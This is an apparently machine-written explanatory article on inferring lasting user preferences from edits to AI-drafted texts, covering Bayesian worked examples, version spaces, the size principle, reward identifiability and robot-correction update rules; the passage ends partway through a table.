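# Single Edits as Ambiguous Evidence of Lasting User Preferences

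## What does a system see when a user edits its draft, and what does it want to know?

Learning from user edits means using the changes people make to machine-written drafts to infer what they will want from later drafts. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, drafts an email, a summary or a medical note, and the user revises it before sending or filing it. People make these edits because they need a text they can use. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the more common kind of training feedback, for which companies pay annotators to compare pairs of answers.

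Suppose a user asks for an email telling a colleague that a meeting has moved. The draft is 80 words long and opens with "I hope this message finds you well". The user deletes that greeting, trims the rest to 40 words, and sends the email. A system that learned the right thing from these edits would save the user some trouble next time. But the user didn't explain the cuts, and could have made them for several different reasons.

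### The protocol

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out the protocol that Misra and colleagues later built on. It runs over T rounds, and each round t has four steps:

1. The user and the surroundings supply a context x_t: the request, and perhaps also the text on the screen, the time or the user's calendar.
2. The system generates a draft y_t.
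3. The user turns the draft into a revised text y′_t. If the user changes nothing, then y′_t = y_t, which Misra and colleagues call an empty edit.
4. The system incurs an edit cost c_t = Δ_edit(y_t, y′_t), a measure of how much the user changed.

The aim is to minimize the total c_1 + … + c_T. There is no separate training period, so every use adds to the total and also provides evidence for the next draft.

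In the example, x is the request plus whatever the system knows about the colleague, y is the 80-word draft and y′ is the 40-word email. The system receives only these, with y′ as plain text, so it doesn't see the reasons for the changes or anything the user tried and then undid. Misra and colleagues describe the user by an unknown probability distribution q(y′ | x, y), so the same person may revise the same draft differently on different days.

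Gao and colleagues measure edit cost by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the revised text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. If each word counts as one token, the distance for the email is 40, and the greeting accounts for 7 of that. Because distances can be very large for long texts, Gao and colleagues also report a normalised version, which divides the distance by the length of the longer of the two texts. This value is 40/80 = 0.5 for the email and can never exceed 1.

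Edit distance is a fair proxy for the effort behind an edit but a poor one for its importance. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, timed four accounting experts as each corrected the same 200 model-written answers. Levenshtein distance correlated with editing time at 0.68, but at only 0.59 when the comparison included the reference material from which the experts could paste, because the measure handles moved and copied blocks badly. In an example from *MindCopilot* (2026), replacing "273 K" with "298 K" changes only a few characters but corrects a substantive error. In the email, most of the edit distance comes from the 33 words outside the greeting, yet the greeting may be the only part that the user would mind seeing again.

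Gao and colleagues add a step to the protocol. Before drafting, the system uses the earlier rounds and the current context to infer a short written description of the user's preferences, f_t, such as "short sentences, no greeting", and adds it to the model's instructions. Users can read and correct this description. The developer also doesn't have to retrain a model for every user, which is expensive and can undo the original model's safety testing. Their algorithm, CIPHER, considerably reduced edit cost in tests with a simulated user, a language model told to edit drafts to fit a preference the experimenters had fixed.

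The framework assumes that a hidden true preference f*_t drives all the edits in a round, and that a system with access to this preference would leave the user as little editing as possible. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because real preferences can vary with context, change over time or depend on information outside the context, and users may make edits inconsistent with their own preferences. Each of these is a different possible explanation for the edits to the email.

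### Four readings of one edit

The obvious interpretation is that the user has a lasting dislike of stock greetings and long emails. Some people do have preferences like these. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight people write delicate emails with AI tools. One said they always replaced this same greeting with a personal one, and another consistently condensed wordy explanations. Both wished the software would save the habit. If the user is like them, the next draft should be short and omit the stock greeting, whoever the recipient is.

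The same cuts could also reflect a preference that applies only in some contexts. Many people write differently to a close colleague than to a client. The participant who condensed everything also described keeping a particular tone for particular groups of people, so one person can have both general and context-specific preferences. Gao and colleagues' simulated user, for example, preferred informal emails without a closing for friends but a professional greeting and closing for reports to superiors. If the cuts reflect this kind of preference, the next email to the colleague should be short, but the next email to a client should keep its greeting.

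The need can be even narrower. Perhaps the user had just told the colleague in the corridor about the move, so the email only had to confirm the new time. The context x does not include that conversation, and the edit should not change how the system writes its next draft. Edits based on information the system lacks are common, at least in medicine. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters for which an AI product had drafted the clinical notes. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support, such as something the clinician observed but never recorded.

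Chat logs support the same conclusion. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the changes that real users later requested. With five guesses each time, the best of eight models predicted 57% of the requests that introduced no new information and only 18% of those that did. For instance, one user had the assistant polish an email asking for a training session, then wanted to add that the session could be held during the team's regular Monday meeting, which the conversation had not mentioned before. These users made their requests in words, which are easier to interpret than silent edits.

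A third possibility is that the user changed their mind. They may have asked for a warm, complete message, seen one, and decided that two lines would do. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which drew design lessons from a project on letting people specify what their feeds should contain, reports that people often refine or change their goals once they see examples. If the user did change their mind, the draft answered the original request well, and the system should take the next request at face value.

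Users' preferences also change over longer periods. *PRISM-X* (2026) invited 530 people to edit the description of ideal AI behaviour that each had written for a study in 2023 until it matched their current preferences. Of these, 248 (46.8%) changed something, though that count includes people who only reworded their description. If the user once liked long, warm emails and no longer does, the system should follow this one edit in its next draft and disregard the many earlier drafts in which the user kept the greeting.

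The edit may also be noise. A user in a hurry may have cut sentences almost arbitrarily, or deleted the greeting by accident while selecting the line below it. The writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) gave varied reasons for editing AI suggestions, including keeping their own voice and avoiding copying. Their simplest edits replaced "however" with "but". A system cannot tell from that swap alone whether the writer dislikes "however" or would have left it alone on another day. If the cuts to the email were noise, the system should not change its next draft because of them.

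Different parts of the same edit can also have different explanations. The user may hate the greeting and have shortened the rest only because of the talk in the corridor.

### What the system has to find out

To use the edit well, a system therefore has to answer several questions that are easy to confuse. One is which changes the user meant as a preference. Jeong and colleagues split each revision into "atomic edits", the smallest changes attributable to a single intent, but the splitting already requires a guess about intent, since deleting the greeting and shortening the body might be two decisions or one. Another question is the preference's scope, the set of contexts in which it applies. "No greeting" could hold for this colleague, for everyone at work, or for all emails.

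The system needs separate evidence of how long a preference will last, because any preference, narrow or broad, can last for days or years. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant wished the software had not retained a temporary mood, and said that if it had to, "one week is enough". Even with good answers to all these questions, the system must still decide whether to drop the greeting from the next draft, wait for another email, or ask. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

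### What ratings and instructions leave out

Other kinds of feedback leave out different information. A rating of three stars out of five for the email would show that something was wrong, but not that the problem was the greeting. An edit shows both where the problem is and how the user fixed it. Misra and colleagues note that a single edit provides three kinds of training signal: a text to imitate, a pair in which the user preferred y′ to y, and a penalty to reduce.

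Imitating y′ makes sense only if y′ is close to what the user really wanted, and that is a strong assumption. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied an early form of this kind of interaction and made a weaker one. If U(x, y) is the value of a result to the user, they suppose that U(x, y′) > U(x, y), and that the correction closes at least some fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best possible result y*:

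U(x, y′) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)], with 0 < α ≤ 1.

Their theory also allows for corrections that fall short of this. They reconstructed rankings from the clicks of 16 students using a search engine. These rankings were better than the originals for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

People also stop editing prose well before it reaches y*. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to revise model-written drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apologies until the drafts sounded like themselves. The revisions moved towards each writer's own style, but by an automatic measure of style they remained closer to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. The participants were still largely content with them. So a system can infer that the user found the 40 surviving words in the email acceptable, but not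 that the user would have chosen them.

A stated instruction can make clear how broadly a preference applies, which a single edit does not. In "Never open with that greeting", the word "never" extends the request to future drafts. But people rarely give instructions like this, and may not know their own preferences well enough to do so. In the PersonaMail study, one participant described spending 20 minutes thinking about nuances before writing, while others typed a label such as "polite" and found that it did not convey what they meant. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found in interviews that users' comments to chatbots frequently lacked detail and were almost entirely about the output at hand. A comment like "Make it shorter" leaves it unclear whether the user wants later drafts to be shorter too, just as cutting the text by hand does.

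### Two ways to get it wrong

A system that learns too little from the email will produce the same greeting next week, and the user will delete it again. Each repeat takes only a few seconds, but the annoyance adds up. If the system learns too much, it will overgeneralize, which means applying an inferred preference outside its true scope. For example, it will strip the greeting from a condolence note or a first message to a client.

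*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors in one experiment. It tested assistants with memory on four simulated users who had preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as when it should ask for confirmation. Memory systems that searched past interactions for relevant evidence chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant without memory, so the users faced the same mistakes. A system that kept its notes in files chose correctly more often, but it applied work preferences to personal matters and personal preferences to work.

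Once current models have a preference on record, they often apply it where they shouldn't. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models a user's preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for following the preference. The models followed it in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs that they answered without hedging. One model wrote the situations and another judged the answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to real use, but real users have described the same problem. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* said an AI companion treated them as "introverted" across situations, although they were sometimes outgoing.

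Overgeneralization can leave a user worse off than no learning would. In the summarization experiments of Gao and colleagues, two methods that inferred a single preference for every kind of document made the simulated user edit more than a system that learned nothing did, although the same methods helped with emails. The amount of editing also understates the harm in one respect. A user who sees an unwanted greeting can delete it, but a missing greeting is easy to overlook, and the client may be the first to notice.

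## Why can one edit not settle which explanation is right?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh rival explanations, and working the email example through it shows how far a single edit can take a system. Each explanation h starts with a prior, P(h), which is its probability before the edit. It also has a likelihood, P(e | h), the probability that the user would make the edit e if h were true. The rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of h after the edit:

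P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′)

The sum runs over all the explanations under consideration, so the posteriors add up to 1.

### The deleted greeting in numbers

This example considers only the deleted greeting and leaves out changes of mind for now. The user may have a lasting preference against stock greetings, may have a context-specific need to drop them only with close colleagues, or may have neither, in which case the deletion is noise. We assume prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for these explanations, in that order. People don't always act on their preferences, so we also assume that a user with either preference deletes the greeting from this email with probability 0.8, and a user with neither does so with probability 0.2. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

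Prior times likelihood comes to 0.24 for the lasting preference, 0.24 for the context-specific need and 0.08 for noise. Dividing each by their sum, 0.56, gives posteriors of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The edit is real evidence, since noise was the most probable explanation before it and is the least probable after it. But it does nothing to separate the two preferences, as the ratio form of the rule makes plain:

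P(lasting | e) / P(specific | e) = [P(lasting) / P(specific)] × [0.8 / 0.8]

The last factor is 1, so the system ends with the ratio it started with. If the user deletes the greeting from a second email to the same colleague, the posteriors become 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. A hundred more such emails would make noise extremely unlikely and leave the two preferences at 0.5 each.

Suppose instead that the second text is a formal letter whose draft opens with the same greeting. A user with the lasting preference again deletes it with probability 0.8. A user who drops greetings only with colleagues has a reason to keep this one, so the probability of deletion is 0.1. If the first edit was noise, the probability stays at 0.2. The tie now breaks toward the lasting preference if the user deletes the greeting, and toward the colleagues-only preference if the user keeps it.

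| What the user has done | Lasting preference | Context-specific need | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Deleted the greeting in one email to the colleague | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Deleted it in two emails to the colleague | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Deleted it in one email and in the formal letter | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Deleted it in one email, kept it in the formal letter | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

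One edit in a different context can therefore help distinguish the two preferences, which repeated edits in the same context cannot do. Whether 0.83 is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The letter provides this evidence only if its draft contains the greeting. If a system drops the greeting everywhere after the first email, the user has nothing to delete, and the system must rely on a user who wants the greeting to notice and put it back.

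The calculation overstates the evidence from repetition because it treats the two deletions as independent. If the user wrote both emails in the same hurried ten minutes, the haste behind the first deletion probably explains the second as well, so the 0.04 figure for noise is too low.

The tie gets worse if a change of mind is also a possible explanation, because a user who changed their mind on seeing the draft is about as likely to delete the greeting as one who has always disliked it. Only the edits before and after this one can help distinguish the two. If the user kept the greeting in a dozen earlier emails to the colleague, a recent shift explains that record much better than a longstanding dislike does. If the user keeps the greeting again next week, the shift probably applied only to that one email. To calculate how likely each explanation is, the system would also need an estimate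 of how often preferences shift. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats as unsolved the general problem of how a system could tell the passing preferences of someone exploring a new hobby from an expert's consistent working style.

### How many rules fit one edit

A single edit also has far more than three or four possible explanations. "Context-specific need" covers many different rules, since the relevant context might be this colleague, the whole team, any short message or any message about meetings. Computer scientists have worked on a better-defined version of this problem in programming by example, where a user shows a system the output they want for a few inputs and the system looks for a program that handles the rest.

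Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, describes an Excel help forum user who wanted to extract numbers such as 865-000-0000 from messy lines of text. From her first examples, an expert wrote a program that took the 12 characters after the first closing bracket, but it failed on a line with no bracket. The second program took the first hyphen, the three characters before it and the eight after it, but failed on a line with a hyphenated name. The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and the user was satisfied. The expert could also have required digits instead of any characters, or required the number to start with 865. The user might never have noticed, because those programs may give the same results on every line she had.

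Gulwani's tool, an add-in for Excel, computes the set of all programs in its language that turn the example input into the example output, rather than choosing one too early. Computer scientists call such a set a version space, and it can be enormous. To get "706" from "425-706-7709", for example, a program could take the second number, the second-to-last block of letters or digits, or the text between the first and last hyphens, and there are many other options. The tool stores the set compactly as a graph, and when the user supplies another example of the same format, it keeps only the programs that fit both. If the remaining programs give different results for a cell, the tool fills in its best guess and highlights the cell for the user to check. In Gulwani's tests on more than 100 problems, it needed at most four rounds of interaction.

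The same counting works for the email. Suppose the system records ten features of the occasion, such as the recipient, the topic and the day of the week, and that a rule's scope requires some of these to match and ignores the others. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scopes fit the first deletion, from "all texts" down to "only occasions exactly like this one". If the user deletes the greeting again on an occasion where all ten features match, all 1,024 still fit. If the new occasion shares only three features with the old one, the only scopes that still fit are those that require no features beyond those three, so 2³ = 8 remain.

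Kept greetings also narrow the set, and they eliminate the most scopes when the occasion is nearly the same. A greeting kept on an occasion that shares three features eliminates only the 8 scopes broad enough to include it. On an occasion that shares nine, it eliminates 512, and every remaining scope requires the tenth feature. This assumes the user follows their rule without exception. With a real user, the system has to lower the probability of rules that fit badly instead of eliminating them.

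The count covers only where a rule applies, but what the rule does is also uncertain. It might delete this particular sentence, delete any pleasantry, or make every text start with the news. Miltner, Gulwani and colleagues (2019) handle the two parts separately in *On the Fly Synthesis of Edit Suggestions*. Their system, Blue-Pencil, monitors a programmer's code changes and offers to repeat them elsewhere. Each rule has a guard, which selects the places to change, and a transformation, which makes the change.

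In the paper's main example, a programmer adds the same filter to two lines of code. Even these two edits fit more than one rule. One rule would add the filter wherever an object called "node" appears, and another would add it to every call of a certain form whose result is assigned to a new variable. If the programmer had also changed the variable's type on both lines, it would be unclear whether to learn one rule or two.

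Blue-Pencil generalizes only from two or more edits that share a rule. If an edit can't be grouped with another, it gets a placeholder explanation that applies only to that edit. Miltner and colleagues try to explain the whole editing history with the fewest rules, because they think simpler explanations tend to match what the user meant. But they note that a rich enough language can cover any set of edits with one rule that lists the cases and predicts nothing.

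In a replay of 37 editing sessions recorded from two outside programmers and one of its authors, Blue-Pencil found every repeated edit, with a precision of 0.89. The false suggestions appeared while the programmer was still typing the repeated edit and vanished once it was complete. According to *Feedback-Driven Semi-Supervised Synthesis of Program Transformations* (2020), which builds on this line of work, adding feedback lets a system predict edits from much less editing history.

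Edits to emails give a system less evidence than edits to code. Repeated code edits usually belong to one job in one sitting, and the programmer sees each suggestion before anything changes. An email user may delete two greetings three weeks apart for unrelated reasons.

### When the narrower rule is the better bet

A system that keeps many rules still has to rank them. Gulwani's tool ranks a program that matches a broad class of characters above one that matches a narrower class. This makes sense for a user who wants one program to handle a whole column and can see at once where it fails.

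The size principle, a well-known idea from the psychology of generalization, points the other way. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, trace it to work by Tenenbaum and Griffiths. Suppose a rule h covers |h| possible cases and examples are drawn at random from those cases. Each example then has probability 1/|h|, and n independent examples have probability 1/|h|ⁿ. If two rules both cover the observed examples, the rule that covers fewer cases makes them more probable, and its advantage grows with every example.

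Suppose the user writes 100 texts a month, 10 of them to this colleague, and the rule covers either texts to this colleague or all texts. One example favours the narrower scope by 10 to 1, and two favour it by 100 to 1, because if the rule covered all texts, it would be an odd coincidence for both examples to involve this colleague.

In the earlier calculation, however, a second email to the colleague left the two preferences tied. The results differ because the size principle assumes what psychologists call strong sampling, in which examples are drawn from the cases that the rule covers. Under weak sampling, cases turn up for reasons unrelated to the rule, and an example only eliminates the rules it contradicts. Ordinary editing is much closer to weak sampling. The user wrote to the colleague because the meeting had moved, so the choice of recipient is no evidence about the user's rule for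 greetings.

Strong sampling does fit a user who picks out three old emails to show the system a style, and it fits a log that contains only edited drafts. If the user disliked the greeting everywhere, there would be a one in a hundred million chance that eight logged deletions all came from emails to a colleague who receives a tenth of the user's texts. A system that also stores untouched drafts has direct evidence that the dislike is limited to that colleague, because it has a record of the greetings the user kept elsewhere.

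Many situations fall between these extremes, and Navarro and colleagues propose a mixture for them. With probability θ an example is strongly sampled, and otherwise it is weakly sampled:

P(x | h, θ) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h| for any x that h covers,

where |X| is the number of all possible cases. If θ is 0.2, one email to the colleague favours the narrower scope by 2.8 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Navarro and colleagues motivate the mixture with someone learning how strong beer is. A second bottle of the same brand adds almost nothing to the first, and even two different Australian lagers are not fully independent evidence about beer in general. In the same way, three emails to one colleague about one meeting amount to little more than a single example.

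People don't apply the size principle uniformly either. In two experiments by Navarro and colleagues, most participants generalized as if they assumed a mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the mixture differed greatly from person to person. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed the principle more often when the experimenter made strong sampling explicit, though still not consistently. Designers therefore have no standard human practice to copy, and how the edits in a particular log came about is a better guide.

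### What unlimited evidence would leave open

Enough varied edits would settle most questions about scope, but another kind of ambiguity would remain even if we knew everything a person does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study how to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function gives a numerical score to each action in each situation. Behaviour depends on what people want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent how well a person pursues what they want by a planner p, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, a full specification of what the person does in every situation. An observer who knows π wants to recover the pair (p, R) that produced it, so that p(R) = π.

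Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. A user who deletes greetings may dislike them and act on that dislike. Or the user may not care about greetings and delete opening lines out of habit. The user may even love greetings and consistently act against that preference. If all three planners produce the same policy, the three users make identical edits in every context, so varied contexts can't tell them apart.

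Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out implausible users like the greeting-lover, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. In any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, a planner that always returns π, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, is about as simple as any pair that fits. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also gives a perverse pair of about the same complexity, so simplicity cannot separate a person's preferences from their exact opposites.

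They also conjecture, with examples but no proof, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones because human irrationality is so intricate. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The basic theorem applies directly to edits. The context and draft are the situation, the revised text is the action, and the one-line proof still works. A system that aims to minimize edit cost only has to predict edits, and the same edits come from a sensible editor, one acting out of habit, and one who loves greetings but acts against that preference. The theorem matters when the goal is a text that is good for the user. Someone who leaves a clumsy sentence alone may like it or may not be reading closely, and the edit cost is zero in both cases.

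The paper's results on simplicity apply here more as an analogy, because no program can compute this measure of complexity in general and practical systems rank explanations in other ways. The paper also applies an earlier worst-case result. Whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward function, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. That holds for drafting too, but the worst case covers every conceivable reward function, including ones that reward gibberish.

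Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what stays open when the observer does know how the person chooses. They treat a source of data as a function f from reward functions to observations. Two reward functions with f(R₁) = f(R₂) look the same however much data arrives, and the true one is then only partially identifiable. Whether this matters depends on the use. If g(R) is what the system finally has to compute, the ambiguity is harmless whenever

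f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

This framework needs only a set of possible preferences and a function from preferences to data, so it applies to edits unchanged. Let f be the user's edits to emails to the colleague. A dislike of all stock greetings and a dislike of them only among colleagues produce the same f. If g is the best next email to the colleague, the ambiguity is harmless, because both preferences mean leaving out the greeting. The ambiguity matters if g is the best formal letter, because only the second preference may allow a stock greeting there. In the worked example, the tie at 0.43 is therefore a problem only when the system writes to someone else.

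Most of the theorems in the paper concern sequential decision problems and describe exactly which changes to a reward function leave the data the same. For edits, they only suggest analogies. One of the more surprising results concerns people who compare two options A and B with values G(A) and G(B) and choose B with probability

exp(βG(B)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, such a person picks an option that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95% of the time. Over unlimited comparisons, the error rate reveals how much better the option is. A person who never errs reveals only the order. By analogy, how regularly a user deletes greetings might indicate how much they mind them. But Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and an editor isn't choosing between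 two finished texts. The user has to think of the alternative and take the trouble to type it.

Skalse and colleagues also find that data from several environments could reduce ambiguity, which fits the lesson of the formal letter. This does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Skalse and colleagues assume a known relation between preferences and choices, which lets varied environments help identify the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann leave that relation unspecified, and no variety of environments can determine it. Both papers also assume more information than a drafting system has. Armstrong and Mindermann assume full knowledge of the person's policy, and Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data that a correctly specified model describes. A single edit, made by a user who may or may not have been in a hurry, leaves many more explanations possible.

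### Priors as the reply

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that preferences can still be inferred from enough data and a few normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share such assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, because they judge each other's wishes from behaviour all the time and often agree. One such assumption, that people usually delete what they don't want, is enough to rule out the greeting-lover.

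Theories of learning from edits contain assumptions of this kind. Misra and colleagues assume that the user's edits satisfy an equation with a known parameter β, and that the user has at least some minimum chance of producing the ideal text from any draft. If both assumptions hold and the user kept revising, the results would approach a fixed point. But a minimum chance above zero can still be so small that a real user would stop long before getting there.

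Designers can also write priors into a system by hand. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant whose prompt instructs a language model to learn from edits to an email only if they concern format and style. For changes of content, such as a corrected date, the model must answer that there is nothing to learn. When it records an edit, it also notes the occasion, for example that the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first writing to a particular person about available dates. Later edits can then show how widely the preference applies. Ignoring content changes is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can miss lasting preferences. A user who adds the room number to every meeting invitation is changing content each time, and would probably like the assistant to learn from it.

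Users can supply a prior themselves. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people chose between pairs of options, and after each choice the system showed them its provisional inferences in words. People could affirm, remove or change these inferences. The method then fits a preference model to the choices while pulling it towards the values that the corrections imply. The study used choices rather than edits, but a system could show users an inference from a deleted greeting in the same way.

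Language models have priors learned from human writing. Before seeing any evidence about the user, a model can plausibly rate "dislikes stock greetings" as far more likely than "dislikes greetings on Tuesdays", and so narrow the 1,024 scopes to a handful. CIPHER, the algorithm of Gao and colleagues, relies on these priors when it prompts a language model for the preference that best explains an edit. It worked well in their experiments, but the conditions were favourable. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the simulated user, so the two probably linked preferences to edits in similar ways, which may not be true of a model and a real person.

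The eight models tested in PairPref often followed a preference in situations that didn't call for it, as if they started with too much weight on broad scopes. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that pretrained models often fail to infer a user's hidden preferences. Training can make their choices resemble those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but their beliefs may still differ, because different beliefs can lead to the same action. In the email example, a model that had wrongly inferred a lasting preference would write the same next email to the colleague as one that had inferred the context-specific need, so its mistake would show only in the letter.

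A prior can therefore break the tie, but only varied evidence can correct the prior if it is wrong. Suppose the system starts with probabilities of 0.45 for the lasting preference, 0.15 for the context-specific need and 0.4 for noise. After the first deletion, the lasting preference has a probability of 0.64 and the context-specific need 0.21. Further emails to the colleague will never change that three-to-one ratio, even if it is wrong. But if the user keeps the greeting in one formal letter, the probabilities become 0.30 for the lasting preference and 0.44 for the context-specific need.

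## Which of the changes in an edit did the user mean as a preference?

Halving the email about the meeting to 40 words also makes its tone cooler and removes some of the background. The user may have wanted only one of these effects and put up with the rest. So even if the edit is known to reflect a lasting preference, a system still has to work out which change the preference was about. This is a credit-assignment problem, which means deciding which of several things that happened together was responsible for a result. Roboticists worked on it first for physical corrections, because someone who pushes a robot arm also changes several things at once.

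### From a push to an update

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee too high above a table, and a person pushes the arm down. A conventional controller yields to the push and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to push again. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treat the push as evidence about how the robot should do the rest of the task.

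They describe a path ξ by a list of numerical features Φ(ξ), such as the mug's height above the table and its tilt. The person's wishes are a list of weights θ, one for each feature, which the robot has to estimate. The value of a path is the weighted sum θ · Φ(ξ). When the person pushes, the robot bends its planned path ξ in the direction of the push, and the result, ξ′, stands for the path the person wanted. The update then follows in three steps:

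1. The person is more likely to choose ξ′ the more it improves on ξ and the less effort it takes. After an approximation that makes the probabilities easy to compute, P(ξ′ | ξ, θ) ≈ exp(θ · Φ(ξ′) − θ · Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ′ − ξ‖²), where λ sets how much the person minds the effort.
2. Before the push, the robot's beliefs about θ form a bell curve with variance α around its current estimate θ̂.
3. By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights after the push are those that maximize θ · [Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)] − ‖θ − θ̂‖²/(2α). The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on θ.

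Setting the derivative to zero gives the new estimate:

θ̂_new = θ̂ + α [Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)]

Each weight moves in proportion to how much the correction changed its feature. The result is not specific to robots. If we replace ξ with a draft y and ξ′ with a revised text y′, it has the same form as a rule that Shivaswamy and Joachims developed for coactive learning.

This "all-at-once" rule treats every change as intended, so it can teach the robot a preference the user doesn't have. Someone who pushes the mug down may tilt it by accident, and the robot then learns that mugs should be carried at a tilt.

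### One feature at a time

Bajcsy, Losey and their co-workers published a remedy in 2018, and the 2021 paper sets it out in full. They assume that each correction has a single intended feature. If the person wanted to change only the weight of feature i, an ideal push would shift the features in the direction J_i = ∂Φ(ξ)/∂θ̂_i. The robot therefore picks the feature whose direction best matches the shift that it observed:

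i* = argmax_i |J_i · [Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)]|

Computing J_i takes too long while the arm is moving, so they assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The rule then updates only the weight of the feature that the correction changed most. The person can still teach several features, one push after another.

In simulation, the restriction made no difference when the user corrected the robot perfectly, but it helped when the corrections were noisy. A simulated user who tended to pull the mug towards their own body while lowering it had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56.

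Losey and colleagues also ran two studies with real people and a seven-jointed robot arm. In the first, ten people corrected a robot that let a cup tilt, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and time with a robot that learned from their pushes than with a conventional one, and rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.10 out of 7, against 1.70 for the conventional robot. They did not find it more predictable. Each task had only one feature to correct, so the two update rules were identical in this study.

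The second study compared the rules directly by having twelve people teach the robot to carry a cup. In one task the cup travelled too high, and in the other it was both too high and at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot ended with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the cup's angle better but learned the height less well. A plausible reason is that a push sometimes tilted the cup more than it lowered it, so the rule discarded the information about height. In both tasks the one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. The time and force they used did not differ significantly between the rules.

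These results suggest that ignoring the smaller changes in a correction keeps a system from learning some preferences the person didn't mean, but also makes it miss some that they did. The evidence is limited because the studies were small, the researchers chose features that people find easy to understand, and they told participants which path to teach.

### When no known feature explains the correction

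Both rules assume the intended feature is on the robot's list. If the list contains only height above the table and the person pushes to keep the mug upright, the robot can only attribute the push to height under either rule. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) therefore have the robot first estimate how well the features on its list explain the correction (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*).

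Their test relies on effort. People who want a particular change usually take a fairly direct route to it. The robot computes u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature changes, and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is again the weight on effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a mug, so β̂ is high. A mostly sideways push that lowers the mug slightly is inefficient, so β̂ is low, and the person probably wanted something else.

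To turn β̂ into a probability, Bobu and colleagues collected corrections from people whom they had told what to correct. They therefore knew which corrections the robot's features could explain, and they fitted a distribution of β̂ to each group. The update becomes

θ̂_new = θ̂ − αw [Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)],

where w is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the known features explain the correction. The sign is negative because the weights here measure costs. When w is 1, this is the all-at-once rule, and when w is close to 0, the weights barely move.

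In Bobu and colleagues' example with the upright mug, a robot without this safeguard learned a false weight for height, and its path began to oscillate. With the safeguard, its path stayed smooth, but it still did not learn to keep the mug upright, because estimating confidence cannot add a missing feature. They also concede that known features may fit a correction by coincidence, and that this becomes more likely as the set of possible explanations grows.

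### The same rules on the email

To apply these rules to the email, suppose the system tracks four features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Length is the word count divided by 100, the greeting is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a language model scores warmth and background detail. The warmth and detail scores in this example are invented. All weights start at 0, and α is 0.5. A negative weight means later drafts should have less of the feature.

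| Feature | Draft | Revised text | Change | New weight, all at once | New weight, one at a time |
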